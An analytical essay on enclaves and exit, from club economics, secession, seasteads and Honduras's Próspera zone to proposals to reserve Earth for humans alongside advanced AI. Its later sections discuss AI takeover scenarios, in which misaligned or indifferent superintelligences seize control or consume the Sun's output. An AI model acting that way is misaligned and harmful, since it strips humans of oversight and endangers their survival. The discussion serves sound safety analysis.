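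This means that agreeing with the founders of a new jurisdiction isn't enough to qualify someone to join. A quiet valley can become noisy if too many people move there, even if they all love quiet. Crowding matters less for a good such as a school system without AI, because additional families who want it mostly help pay for it.

An independent jurisdiction must also be able to turn people away. Tiebout mentions zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors" as ways to keep a town at its best size. In the American suburbs of the 1950s, such agreements also kept out Black families. The power to exclude can protect a prejudice just as effectively as a shared good, and the economics of clubs provides no way to distinguish between the two.

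*The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'*, which draws on an unpublished comment by Buchanan, argues that he disagreed with Tiebout about mobility and thought it caused inefficiency, though economists often present the two theories as companions. Mobility could cause inefficiency because people deciding whether to move compare their own gains and losses. They have no reason to count the crowding they add to one place or the unpaid share of the bill they leave behind in another.

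### How large a country should be

In Tiebout's model, people move between fixed communities. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, instead considered what happens when people stay where they are and borders move. A large country can spread the cost of its courts, army and roads over many taxpayers, while a small one can fit its policies more closely to what its citizens want.

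Their world is a line from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along it. Position on the line stands for both geography and opinion, so people who live close together also want similar policies. Every country has one government, which sits at some point on the line. In the notation that Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, uses to restate the model, each person's well-being is

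*g*(1 − *al*) + *y* − *t*

- *g* is what the government's services are worth to somebody at exactly the same point on the line.
- *a* is the fraction of that value lost per unit of distance.
- *l* is the person's distance from the government.
- *y* is income, and *t* is tax.

One more symbol, *k*, is the cost of running a government, which is the same however many people it serves.

The efficient number of countries follows in a few steps:

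1. Divide the line into *N* equal countries, each with its government in the middle. A country is 1/*N* wide, so the people at its edges are 1/(2*N*) from the government, and the average distance is 1/(4*N*).
2. The average person therefore loses *ga*/(4*N*) to distance.
3. *N* governments cost *Nk*. The population adds up to 1, so this is also the average tax.
4. The total cost per person is *Nk* + *ga*/(4*N*). One more country raises the first term by *k* and lowers the second by about *ga*/(4*N*²). The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives *N* = √(*ga*/4*k*).

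If *ga*/*k* is 400, the efficient number is √100, or 10 countries.

The number of countries is different if creating or abolishing one takes a majority vote in each country affected. When a single country covering the whole line splits in two, capitals at ¼ and ¾ replace the one at ½. Everyone in the two outer quarters, half the population, is now a quarter of the line closer to a government. People near the old capital lose out, so the average gain is only an eighth. The outer half therefore gain twice the average, and they need very few other votes to win. The same ratio holds for each further increase in the number of countries. A majority therefore votes as though distance mattered twice as much as it does on average, and the number of countries becomes √(*ga*/2*k*). With *ga*/*k* at 400, this is √200, or about 14.

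The table shows the cost to different people, in units of *k*.

| | 10 countries | 14 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 10 | 14 |
| Average person's loss from distance | 10 | 7.1 |
| Average person's total cost | 20 | 21.1 |
| Total cost for someone next to the government | 10 | 14 |
| Total cost for someone at the border | 30 | 28.3 |

The four extra countries make the average person about 6% worse off. People at the borders gain a little, and those near a capital lose a lot.

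One remedy would be for people near the capital to pay people near the border to stay. In *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, Spolaore (2022) notes that such payments have been rare. They can be costly to run and hard to promise credibly. Because they depend on people's preferences rather than their incomes, they can also mean taxing the poor to keep the rich from leaving. Income-based transfers are common, but they are at least as likely to encourage secession as to prevent it.

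Radax reran the model on a computer with populations clustered in various ways and found that the "too many countries" result depends heavily on the population being evenly spread. He calls the result "the exception, not the rule". He also cites an objection by the economist Allan Drazen that towns may shift their borders a little for economic reasons but countries rarely do. These criticisms weaken the exact formulas more than the trade-off itself.

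The trade-off is sharp for a small enclave because few people share the fixed costs of government. Suppose courts, police and a border service cost at least 50 million a year for any population up to half a million. That is at least 100 each for 500,000 people, but 10,000 each for 5,000. The enclave can reduce the cost by using another country's port, hospital and army. A small country with access to foreign markets also doesn't need a large one of its own, and Alesina and Spolaore predict more countries as economic integration increases. In *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (1996), they also predict that countries will break up more when war becomes less likely. But each of these savings makes the enclave more dependent on its neighbours, who could make its small size expensive again by closing the port or the market.

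### Who leaves and who stays

The models so far cover the benefits and drawbacks of where people end up. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how leaving affects the place left behind. He contrasted exit with voice, his word for complaining and organising to improve an organisation or country that is getting worse.

Hirschman saw in Nigeria that customers can leave a service without making it improve. The railways there stayed bad despite strong competition from lorries. Economists had tended to assume that a firm losing customers would have to improve or close, but public money covered the railways' losses, so losing customers didn't frighten the managers. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would have complained the most. Schools can decline in the same way if the parents who care most about quality are the first to take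 their children out.

A group that leaves to protect a shared good may make that good harder for its old neighbours to keep. If every parent who objects to AI teachers moves to an enclave to get the school they want, no one is left at the old school to argue for keeping some human teachers. The children who stay then get a more automated school than they would have had otherwise. This mechanism supports Samuelson's complaint about people who abdicate from their community instead of improving it.

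Exit doesn't always weaken voice. Hirschman recognised that a believable threat to leave can make those in charge listen, and he later wrote about East Germany in 1989, where emigration and street protests reinforced each other. The effect seems to depend on whether the people in charge suffer from the departures, which East Germany's rulers couldn't ignore but Nigeria's railway managers could.

Who can leave depends largely on money. Tiebout's imaginary residents live on dividends, but most people need a job near home. Many also have a relative to look after or a passport that few countries accept, and children have no say. When better-off people leave first, the town loses their taxes. Suppose a town of 1,000 households spends 10 million a year on services, and the richest 200 households pay half of it. The other 800 pay 6,250 each. If the rich households leave and the services cost the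 same, the bill for those who remain doubles to 12,500 each. Some of them will want to leave too, but will be less able to afford it.

An enclave's founders could soften this by paying an exit charge or by reserving places for people who can't pay. Either would make separation more expensive, and estimates of its cost should include that expense.

### Secession

The most complete form of independence is a state of one's own. Radax counts more than 140 of today's 193 states as having gained sovereignty since 1900. But most of them emerged from collapsing empires or left with the agreement of their parent state, and a small group with an unpopular cause can't expect either.

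A region's bid for independence depends heavily on whether the existing state agrees to it. Before Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, the British government promised to respect the result, and 55% of voters chose to stay in the United Kingdom. Catalonia's parliament declared independence from Spain in October 2017 without any such promise. The Spanish government dismissed the Catalan government the same day and took over its powers, and no other state recognised the new republic.

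Secession also applies to everyone in the territory, including people who voted against it. A group that wants a place for willing members only would have to find empty land or persuade a government to lend it some.

### Platforms at sea

The emptiest places left for a new jurisdiction are at sea. In the early 1970s Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, and his associates chose the Minerva Reefs, some 400 km south-west of Tonga, which are under water at high tide. They shipped in sand to raise part of the reef above the waves and in January 1972 declared the Republic of Minerva, intended as a state without taxes. The founders considered the reefs unclaimed, but Tonga's king responded to the declaration by claiming them in June, and a Tongan expedition took down the republic's flag. Other governments in the region backed Tonga.

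In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived in a small floating cabin off Phuket. It was a seastead, a permanent home at sea meant to lie outside any government's territory. Its builders said it was in international waters, just beyond the 12 nautical miles of sea that belong to Thailand outright. The Thai authorities accused the couple of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy arrived, and in April the navy towed the cabin away.

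The builders overlooked the exclusive economic zone. The 1982 convention that gave coastal states control of their fish out to 200 nautical miles also gave them the sole right to authorise artificial islands and many other structures there. Building further out doesn't create a country either. Under the convention, no state may claim part of the high seas, and an artificial island doesn't count as an island with waters of its own. A floating home beyond 200 miles can sail under the flag of a willing country, but that country's law then applies to it. If it flies no flag, any country's navy may board and inspect it.

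Seasteaders have therefore also looked for governments willing to host them. In 2017 French Polynesia signed an agreement with the Seasteading Institute, an American non-profit that promotes floating cities, to explore building one in a lagoon. The government dropped the project in 2018 after local opposition.

### Próspera and the charter cities

A charter city is a place where a state allows different rules from those in the rest of the country. The economist Paul Romer popularised the idea in 2009. In his version, a poor country sets aside empty land, and a second, better-governed country helps run the city and guarantees its rules. The guarantee is meant to reassure investors and residents, who won't come if the host's next government can change the rules.

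Honduras adopted the idea without a foreign state as guarantor. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history from an outlet fiercely opposed to the zones, describes how they began. Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow them. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012, after opponents had filed more than 50 challenges. That December, Congress removed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had ruled against the scheme. In January 2013 it changed the constitution again to create very similar zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs, with their own taxes, courts, customs, labour rules and police.

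The first zone, Próspera, opened on the island of Roatán nearly seven years after the enabling law, with money from Silicon Valley venture funds. Nearby villagers feared that the state would take their land to expand it, though Próspera said it would never ask for that. The zones became a national controversy, and Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish them. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

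In late 2022 Próspera filed a claim against Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, arguing that the country had promised it fifty years of legal stability. It is claiming about $10.7 billion, roughly a quarter of Honduras's annual economic output. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but this didn't end the case, which was already under way. Mason (2026) reports in *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* that the country's renewed membership took effect on 16 August 2026. Honduras rejoined to win back foreign investors, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

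Rejoining didn't revive the zones, which "remain legally void" (Cruz, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, 2026). Próspera has stayed anyway. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), published in June, reports that it was consolidating its hold on its land in Roatán while continuing the arbitration. In September the state's attorney filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and the company responded by proposing talks with the attorney's office and other institutions (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). Ortega's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* (2026) reports that the head of Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council also wanted talks and called the court's ruling a starting point that left some matters unresolved. By late October Tercera Información was warning of a new push to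 bring such zones back.

Próspera thus has land, buildings and a very large arbitration claim, but no charter that Honduran courts accept. Winning the arbitration might not change that, because the ICSID convention requires states to enforce only the payment of money. Payment could fully compensate an investor, but residents who moved there for the rules would need either to get those rules back or to find another host and be willing to start again.

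The next test may come in the United States. In March 2023 Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. By 2025 a lobby group called the Freedom Cities Coalition was working on draft legislation for cities with exemptions from federal regulation. An exemption from a federal statute generally needs an act of Congress, which a later Congress can repeal. American courts have sometimes made the government pay for breaking promises of regulatory relief. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that savings banks could claim damages from the government after Congress withdrew special accounting rules that regulators had promised them, but the ruling did not restore the rules.

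### What might hold a host to its promise

Minerva, the Thai seastead and Próspera had different legal theories, but each depended on a government's permission or indifference and could lose it. Tonga sent an expedition, Thailand sent its navy, and Honduras needed only a vote and a court ruling. In each case the boundary failed when a state stopped tolerating it, however small the spillovers, so calculating spillovers at the founding would not have predicted the failure.

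One way founders try to hold a government to its promise is to make breaking it expensive, which is the idea behind Próspera's lawsuit. Even a 10% chance of paying $10.7 billion has an expected cost of more than $1 billion, which should make a finance minister hesitate. The threat may be part of why Próspera is still there. But it didn't stop the repeal, and a huge claim against a poor country can also make an enclave more hated.

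An independent jurisdiction can also protect itself by being too useful for its host to close. Hong Kong, which Romer held up as a model, is the best evidence both for and against this. China promised in a treaty with Britain to leave the city's system alone for fifty years from 1997. At the handover, Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of mainland China's. By 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law that ended much of the city's political freedom, Hong Kong's economy was less than 3% the size of the mainland's. The share fell because the mainland had become much richer, which also meant it needed Hong Kong less.

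Seasteaders reply that a floating community can leave. If homes are detachable, a resident who dislikes the government can tow the house elsewhere, which brings Tiebout's first assumption, that people can move freely, closer to the truth. Detachable homes would make governments at sea compete harder for residents, but they offer less protection from a coastal state with a navy. The couple off Phuket escaped but lost their home.

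The founders' most persuasive reply is that staying put isn't safe either. A minority in an ordinary democracy also lives under rules that the next election can change, and it has no treaty or arbitration clause to fall back on. That is a good reason to think an insecure enclave may be better than none. But the comparison has to include what people give up to move there. If the rules change, a family that sold its house and left its jobs to join an enclave is worse off than one that never moved.

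Some enclaves do last. The monasteries of Mount Athos, in northern Greece, have governed themselves for about a thousand years and still bar women from the peninsula. Greece's constitution protects their autonomy, and the other member states recognised their special status when Greece joined what is now the European Union. The monks have outlived several empires without a significant army. They want little that their neighbours want, and most Greeks share their religion. A community that leaves because it disagrees with the majority won't have such shared beliefs to rely on, so it will need a host whose voters at least don't mind it.

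## Reserving the Earth or part of it

A preserve that covered the whole Earth would have no host country to evict it and no neighbour upstream. Because it would contain the entire atmosphere, its people could mostly secure a stable climate for themselves, which no single country can do. Its neighbours would be in space, and writers on the subject usually expect those neighbours to be AI systems, or minds descended from humans but very unlike them.

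### Why anyone would reserve a planet

The online essay *Sanctuary for Humans* argues that guaranteeing people a preserve would help them think clearly about the future. It supposes that people have made AI safe and now have to choose what the rest of the universe will contain. They could fill it with biological humans much like today's, or with something stranger, such as digital people living in simulated worlds. The stranger future might be better. If a simulated life is worth as much as a physical one and uses far fewer resources, the same universe could hold thousands or millions of times as many good lives. But people who expect to be replaced will probably reject that future however good the case for it is. The essay compares their position to reasoning "with a gun pointed at your head". It proposes promising everyone now alive a permanent home on a walled-off Earth or in a walled-off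 Solar System before deciding what to do with everything else. This would set aside one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴).

A promise to reserve the Earth, or part of it, helps only if people believe it before they choose. It may also leave out much of what they fear, since people who feel personally safe can still dread a universe in which their grandchildren are a curiosity on one small planet. Safety could also make voters too quick to approve, because those who will live in the reserved area have less reason to check carefully what they are approving outside it.

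Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose a preserve for a different reason, as a compromise between two moral views. They imagine a genie that grants one wish and can do anything physics allows, but can't reason morally. Somebody who wants as much happiness as possible might ask it to rearrange all matter, human bodies included, into whatever is happiest. Somebody who values the life that already exists would be horrified. Baum and Owe suggest keeping the Earth and a region around it for humans and other Earth life, and reshaping the rest of the reachable cosmos to hold as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should go, which values to pursue beyond it and what people should do inside it.

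Neither side would give up much. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and is one of at least 100 billion galaxies, so the preserve could be enormous and still take up almost none of the universe. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed reserving the whole Milky Way. Those who want to preserve Earth life would lose the chance to spread it beyond the preserve, but so far humans have sent only five probes towards interstellar space.

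Some people will object to the compromise because, if value is what matters, there is no reason to exempt the Earth. Baum and Owe agree that favouring humans merely for being human is wrong, and they admit that they can't definitively answer this objection. Other critics think that natural processes have value even on lifeless worlds, and would leave the whole cosmos as it is. Baum and Owe reply that nobody would think it good to turn the Earth into another dead planet, so turning dead planets into something better looks like an improvement. They consider the case for their proposal strong but not definitive.

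Baum and Owe also offer two practical arguments. Guaranteeing that the Earth is left alone might prevent a war between people who want to build such powerful technology and people who fear it. It would also be a hedge against error. If an AI told to maximise happiness misunderstood and covered the cosmos with smiley faces, the Earth would survive. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI that misunderstands "happiness" could also misunderstand "leave the Earth alone". They concede in a footnote that some failures would also breach the boundary.

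The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) imagines a more modest version, which divides the surface of one planet into three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain factories and computers but no biological life. Humans, robots and people with enhanced bodies live together in mixed zones. Human-only zones exclude enhanced people and any machine as intelligent as a person. The zones are meant to let people choose how much they deal with machines, much as Tiebout's residents choose a town. Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last, because it relies on superintelligent machines continuing to respect human property.

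His zones also share one atmosphere, so pollution from a machine zone could drift into a human-only zone, as a factory's pollution can reach a nearby town. Reserving the whole Earth would avoid this problem, but anyone who wanted to live among advanced machines would have to leave the planet or outvote the people who didn't.

### What the boundary has to cover

A preserve has to secure more than territory.

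| What it needs | What could go wrong | What the rules would have to say |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Outsiders mine it, build on it or buy it | Nobody may sell land to outsiders, at any price |
| Air and water | Industry inside or nearby pollutes them | Limits on emissions, including heat |
| Orbits | Debris destroys satellites, or structures crowd the sky | Control over traffic near the Earth |
| Sunlight | Collectors block it or add heat of their own | A clear path to the Sun and a cap on extra heat |
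| Entry | Barred machines, software or people arrive | A definition of who and what may come in |

The ban on selling land matters because a preserve could disappear through voluntary sales alone. If outsiders are much richer than the people inside, they can make each landowner an offer that is hard to refuse, and every sale leaves the remaining owners with a smaller and less familiar world. Each seller gets the full price but bears only a small part of the loss. This ordinary externality is a reason to ban sales, even though some owners would be better off if they could sell.

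A preserve with full title to its land would still have no right to the orbits above it, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any state to claim part of outer space.

The entry rule will probably cause the most arguments. If lawmakers ban "AI", they have to decide whether the ban covers a hospital's scanning software. If they admit only unenhanced humans, they have to decide what happens to a resident who gets a brain implant to treat Parkinson's disease. Software can also enter by radio, without anyone crossing the border.

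### What it costs to leave the Sun on

Sparing the Earth its sunlight looks extremely cheap.

1. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius, about 6.37 million metres.
2. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance to the Sun, about 149.6 billion metres.
3. The Earth's share is therefore π*R*² / 4π*d*², or *R*² / 4*d*². That is 4.06 × 10¹³ divided by 8.95 × 10²², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

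The Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. *The Solar Constant*, by Kennewell and McDonald, puts the Sun's output at 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts and the amount the Earth intercepts at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not leave the Earth alone just because the Solar System is so big, as some people conclude. If the AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output, leaving a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collected by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He would also have to want to. Similarly, an AI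 with no interest in the Earth would collect slightly more energy without the hole, and it would have no reason to forgo that energy just because the amount is small.

To pay for their sunlight, humans would have to produce something that an AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same sunlight. Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at producing everything, as long as each specialises. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both parties go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay.

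He also expects at least one AI to want all the sunlight. Developers make money from systems that work persistently at hard problems, so a company that built an AI content with a single solar panel would call it a failure and build a different one.

The argument is sound but narrow. It shows that an indifferent power won't spare people merely because sparing them would take few resources, but it doesn't show that the power will be indifferent. Most of the replies on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, are about whether it will be.

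One commenter preferred a different comparison. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into one that makes $170 billion. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree, because you are asking to keep something you already had. Another commenter pointed out that people set aside national parks, which may well take up a bigger share of the land than the Earth does of the planets' mass (about 0.2%). One reply was that parks tend to be on land of little economic value. The response was that nobody may build a city in a park, which is a real sacrifice.

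Others doubted that an AI's slight concern for humans would be enough to keep them alive. The AI might be willing to give up a few resources for human survival, but if its industry is taking the Earth apart, air and food would no longer be freely available, and supplying them would take far more. Humans may also be only one claimant among many if every earlier generation of AI can ask for its own planet on the same grounds.

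*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to quantify this. It assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and that keeping humans alive would mainly delay their industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. Over the long run, the delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could ever reach. Even a faint preference for human survival could outweigh a loss that small, though it might not if the AIs were very impatient, or were racing one another and couldn't agree to slow down. The notes put the chance that such a small motive exists and is enough at about 70%, and the chance of human extinction after a takeover, from all causes, at about 25%. These are guesses, and a commenter who accepted most of the reasoning put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

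The more troubling part of the notes, for anyone who wants a preserve, is that keeping the Earth intact would take more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter, which would in turn take more than scanning their brains and running them as software. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies use about 800 billion watts. The Earth receives over 200,000 times as much from the Sun, though the real gap is smaller because growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore keep everyone alive in sealed buildings but let the oceans boil, destroying everything else a preserve is meant to protect.

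*On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 post, expects that humans would dismantle the Sun for raw material even if they stay in charge. One commenter disagrees and thinks that any even vaguely democratic government would refuse, because most people will want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. If the commenter is right, a rule protecting the Sun would be popular, and the people of a preserve would have allies outside it.

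### Heat from the collectors

The figure of one part in 2.2 billion includes the sunlight but not the heat from the collectors. Nearly all the light energy they absorb becomes heat, which they have to radiate away.

Suppose a shell surrounds the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, complete except for a hole that lets the Earth's sunlight through. If the shell gives off its heat evenly in all directions, the Earth receives about as much energy in infrared from the shell as in sunlight through the hole, so the total roughly doubles. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, and the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19. The Earth would therefore end up about 50°C hotter, even though it received the same sunlight as before.

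Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied this problem for collectors made of solar panels. Spheres inside the Earth's orbit either get too hot to work well or interfere too much with the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A sphere that encloses the Earth traps heat, and a complete swarm of this kind would warm the planet by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon, and would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity while warming the Earth by just under 3°C. Peters told pv magazine that this is similar to the warming the world is already heading for, and he thinks the builders would first need a way to control the planet's temperature.

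Preserving the Earth this way means giving up about 78% of the sunlight that a complete sphere would catch, because the partial sphere covers only 22% of the sky at that distance. That is more than a billion times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Builders might find a way to give up less, such as collectors that send their heat away from the Earth, and the actual loss is probably somewhere between those two amounts. The loss will matter to builders in a hurry, because at first the Sun is the only star anyone can use, though it is almost nothing compared with the output of a septillion star systems. A treaty that guaranteed the Earth's sunlight but did not cover heat would be nearly worthless.

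Tegmark's zones have a smaller version of this problem, because heat from the machine zones would also warm the human-only zones. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If machine zones ran on fusion power and released heat equal to 1% of that, or about 60 times humanity's current energy use, the same fourth-root rule gives a warming of 0.7°C, before melting ice and extra water vapour add to it. At 10%, the warming is about 7°C.

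### How existing reserves have fared

People have been running preserves for other species for well over a century, and their neighbours have mostly been indifferent to what lives inside. Laurance, Useche and colleagues (2012), in *Averting biodiversity collapse in tropical forest protected areas*, studied 60 reserves in 36 countries. They interviewed 262 researchers, most of whom had worked in the same forest for about two decades, about how 31 groups of animals and plants had changed over the previous 20 to 30 years. They combined the ten best-studied groups into an index of each reserve's health. By this index, about half the reserves were in fairly serious decline. Large predators and large-seeded trees were among the groups that suffered, while invasive species and human diseases increased.

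The team also recorded changes in a strip 3 km wide around each reserve. Changes there seemed to matter nearly as much as changes inside, and the two tended to occur together. This doesn't prove that the harm crossed the boundary, because a new road can bring hunters to both sides. The data also rest on what experts recalled in interviews, though 86% of 59 independent sets of measurements supported their accounts and none showed the opposite trend.

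Later work is more encouraging. *Standardized Assessment of Biodiversity Trends in Tropical Forest Protected Areas* (Beaudrot, Ahumada and colleagues, 2016) used automatic cameras in 15 reserves and found no general decline among ground-living mammals and birds, though the records covered only three to eight years. Reserves also keep most of their trees. *A Global Analysis of Deforestation in Moist Tropical Forest Protected Areas* puts the median loss at 0.12% of a reserve's forest per year between 2000 and 2012, or 11% over a century at that rate. The average was higher, at 0.4% a year or 33% over a century, because a few reserves were losing forest fast. Larger reserves typically lost a smaller share, which is consistent with small enclaves having more border relative to their area. *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover* finds that reserves lose less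 forest than unprotected land.

Legal protection can be fairly good at stopping logging but worse at preserving the species that live in a forest. Laurance and colleagues warn that satellite images don't show most of the changes on the ground. A human preserve could fail in the same way, losing its way of life while its villages and coastlines remained intact, so its founders would need to decide early what to measure.

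The best-known warning comes from Germany, where volunteers caught flying insects in tent-like traps at 63 protected sites between 1989 and 2016. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017), in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years*, weighed the insects and found that the weight of a season's catch fell by 76% over that period. Most of the sites lay among farmland, and the changes in weather, land use and vegetation that the team measured couldn't explain the drop. The study's main weakness is that volunteers sampled 37 of the sites in only one year, so the trend comes largely from comparing different places at different times.

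Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues (2024), in *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, sampled 21 German reserves in 2020 and 2021 with the same kind of trap and found no recovery. The traps ran in lines from farm fields into the reserves, and catches rose from the edge towards the centre, as one would expect if something harmful was coming from the fields. Wind-blown pesticide is an obvious possible cause. *Drastic decline of extensive grassland species in Central Europe since 1950* attributes some decline to it but far more to changes in land use. Another team argued in *Nature* in 2023 that unusual weather accounts for much of the insect decline. *Insect Decline*, a 2021 review, describes criticism of the field's methods and some contrary results from the United States, but finds that most studies show a fall and disagree mainly about its size.

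If the farmers' spraying did contribute to the insects' deaths inside the reserves, it was an unintended side effect of ordinary farming nearby, which is roughly how Yudkowsky expects an indifferent AI to cause harm. Unlike insects, people can monitor their own air, complain and bargain, but it is unclear how much this would help against neighbours much more capable than themselves.

### Residents who never agreed to it

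*Sanctuary for Humans* makes its promise to people alive today. Barring great advances in medicine, nearly all of them will be dead in about 120 years, and everyone in the preserve will have been born there.

A compromise is fair to the people who negotiate it, because nobody has to accept something they object to. But as Baum and Owe recognize, it is physically impossible for everyone it affects to take part. Future people can at best have proxies. The decision also determines who those future people will be, and a proxy for the humans who might live in the preserve could want something quite different from a proxy for the digital minds who might exist instead.

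Courts already deal with a small version of this. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, to protect the community's way of life. Justice Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the children should have a say because they might want to become pianists or astronauts and find that they couldn't.

A right to leave, the usual answer, helps a teenager in a preserve only if they know what life outside is like and some place outside will take them. They would also need to be able to come back, which conflicts with the entry rule. Someone who leaves at 20 and accepts an enhanced memory may be the sort of person the preserve exists to exclude, so trying life outside could mean never going home. Parents face a crueller choice if outsiders can cure their child's cancer with technology that the preserve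 bans. Unless the rules make an exception, they have to choose between treating the child and keeping their home. But a preserve that makes an exception for every illness will soon depend on the technology it was meant to keep out.

Each generation could instead vote on whether to keep the preserve closed. This is fairer, but a decision to open it may be impossible to undo, unlike a decision to keep it closed. If each generation has a 5% chance of voting to open it, the chance that it is still closed after 20 generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Founders who want the preserve to last will be tempted to require a very large majority to open it, which gives them a good deal of power over people living long after their deaths.

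### Staying alive and staying in charge

A commenter under *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguishes two levels of success, a lower one in which humanity survives and a higher one in which it also keeps control of the future. An AI that is slightly kind but otherwise pursues its own ends might let humanity live but keep control for itself. Redwood Research similarly says that an AI takeover would leave people without power even if nobody died.

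The sanctuary proposal assumes the higher level of control, since its purpose is to help humans decide about the rest of the universe. But humans could lose that control by making the decision. Once they have handed everything outside the sanctuary to minds far more powerful than themselves, the sanctuary lasts only as long as those minds respect its boundary or the residents can defend it. The residents would still run their own schools and elections, but they would have no real say over their supply of sunlight.

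A ban on AI inside the preserve makes this worse. The strategy-stealing assumption requires that a community can copy its rivals' strategies. A community without AI systems of its own can't do that, so its influence will shrink while theirs grows. It probably can't have both a familiar human world and a competitive share of power in the same place.

The residents could keep some of their power outside the preserve. They might own resources in space, with trustworthy AI systems managing those resources for them, or hold a veto over anything that affects the Earth's light and heat. They could then live without advanced AI while it worked for them elsewhere. But the AI systems would have to stay loyal for centuries while the residents understood less and less of what those systems did, and the residents might be the last to learn of any conflict with them.

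## Giving each group its own territory in space

A preserve sets aside one place for one group and leaves the rest of the universe to everybody else. A more even-handed proposal is to give every group its own territory and rely mostly on distance instead of borders. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away, and smoke, noise and sewage don't travel between stars. The spillover share *s* in the earlier formula for what leaks in is therefore practically zero for most everyday goods, though not for a deliberate attack. Space also has so much room that groups with very different aims might each get nearly all they want.

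### One galaxy for some, the rest for others

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, describes a hypothetical future with two moral camps. Most people hold fairly ordinary views and want a flourishing version of the kind of life people already value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible and can always use more space to create it. The first group takes the Milky Way, and the second takes every other galaxy that ships can reach. Each gets a future very close to the best by its own standards, possibly even if one group is much smaller.

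Suppose ships can reach a billion galaxies, the first group needs only one to be fully satisfied, and the utilitarians' satisfaction is proportional to how many they hold.

| Division | Ordinary views | Total utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Half the galaxies each | 100% | 50% |
| Milky Way to the first group, the rest to the second | 100% | 99.9999999% |

The first group loses nothing in the second division, because it had no use for the other half a billion galaxies.

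Dividing space between groups works when at least one of them wants only a limited amount. It can also work when the groups want different things. One group might need rocky planets at a comfortable temperature, while another can use any matter at all. Some people care especially about the Solar System, and some would rather have a little now than a lot in a million years. Sometimes the groups don't need to separate. If one wants its people to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise, they could build a single society whose people are both.

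Dividing space between groups fails when each group wants all of it. If two groups' satisfaction rises in proportion to the number of galaxies they have, an even split gives each 50% of the satisfaction it would get from having them all, and any other split helps one group only at the other's expense. Similar groups can be the hardest to reconcile. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both want resources devoted to worship, but of different gods. Either would find it easier to reach a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

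It's hard to know how common such unlimited wants will be. Most people today would struggle to think of a use for a second planet. But Forethought expects very rich people to spend more and more on whichever of their wants are slowest to be satisfied, and those wants may not be noble. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or to have larger monuments than a rival. If both rivals want the larger monument, dividing space between them can't satisfy both.

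Having its own territory also doesn't help a group that cares about what happens in other groups' territories. For example, a group that can't accept cruelty anywhere won't be satisfied with having its own galaxy free of cruelty.

### What space law allows

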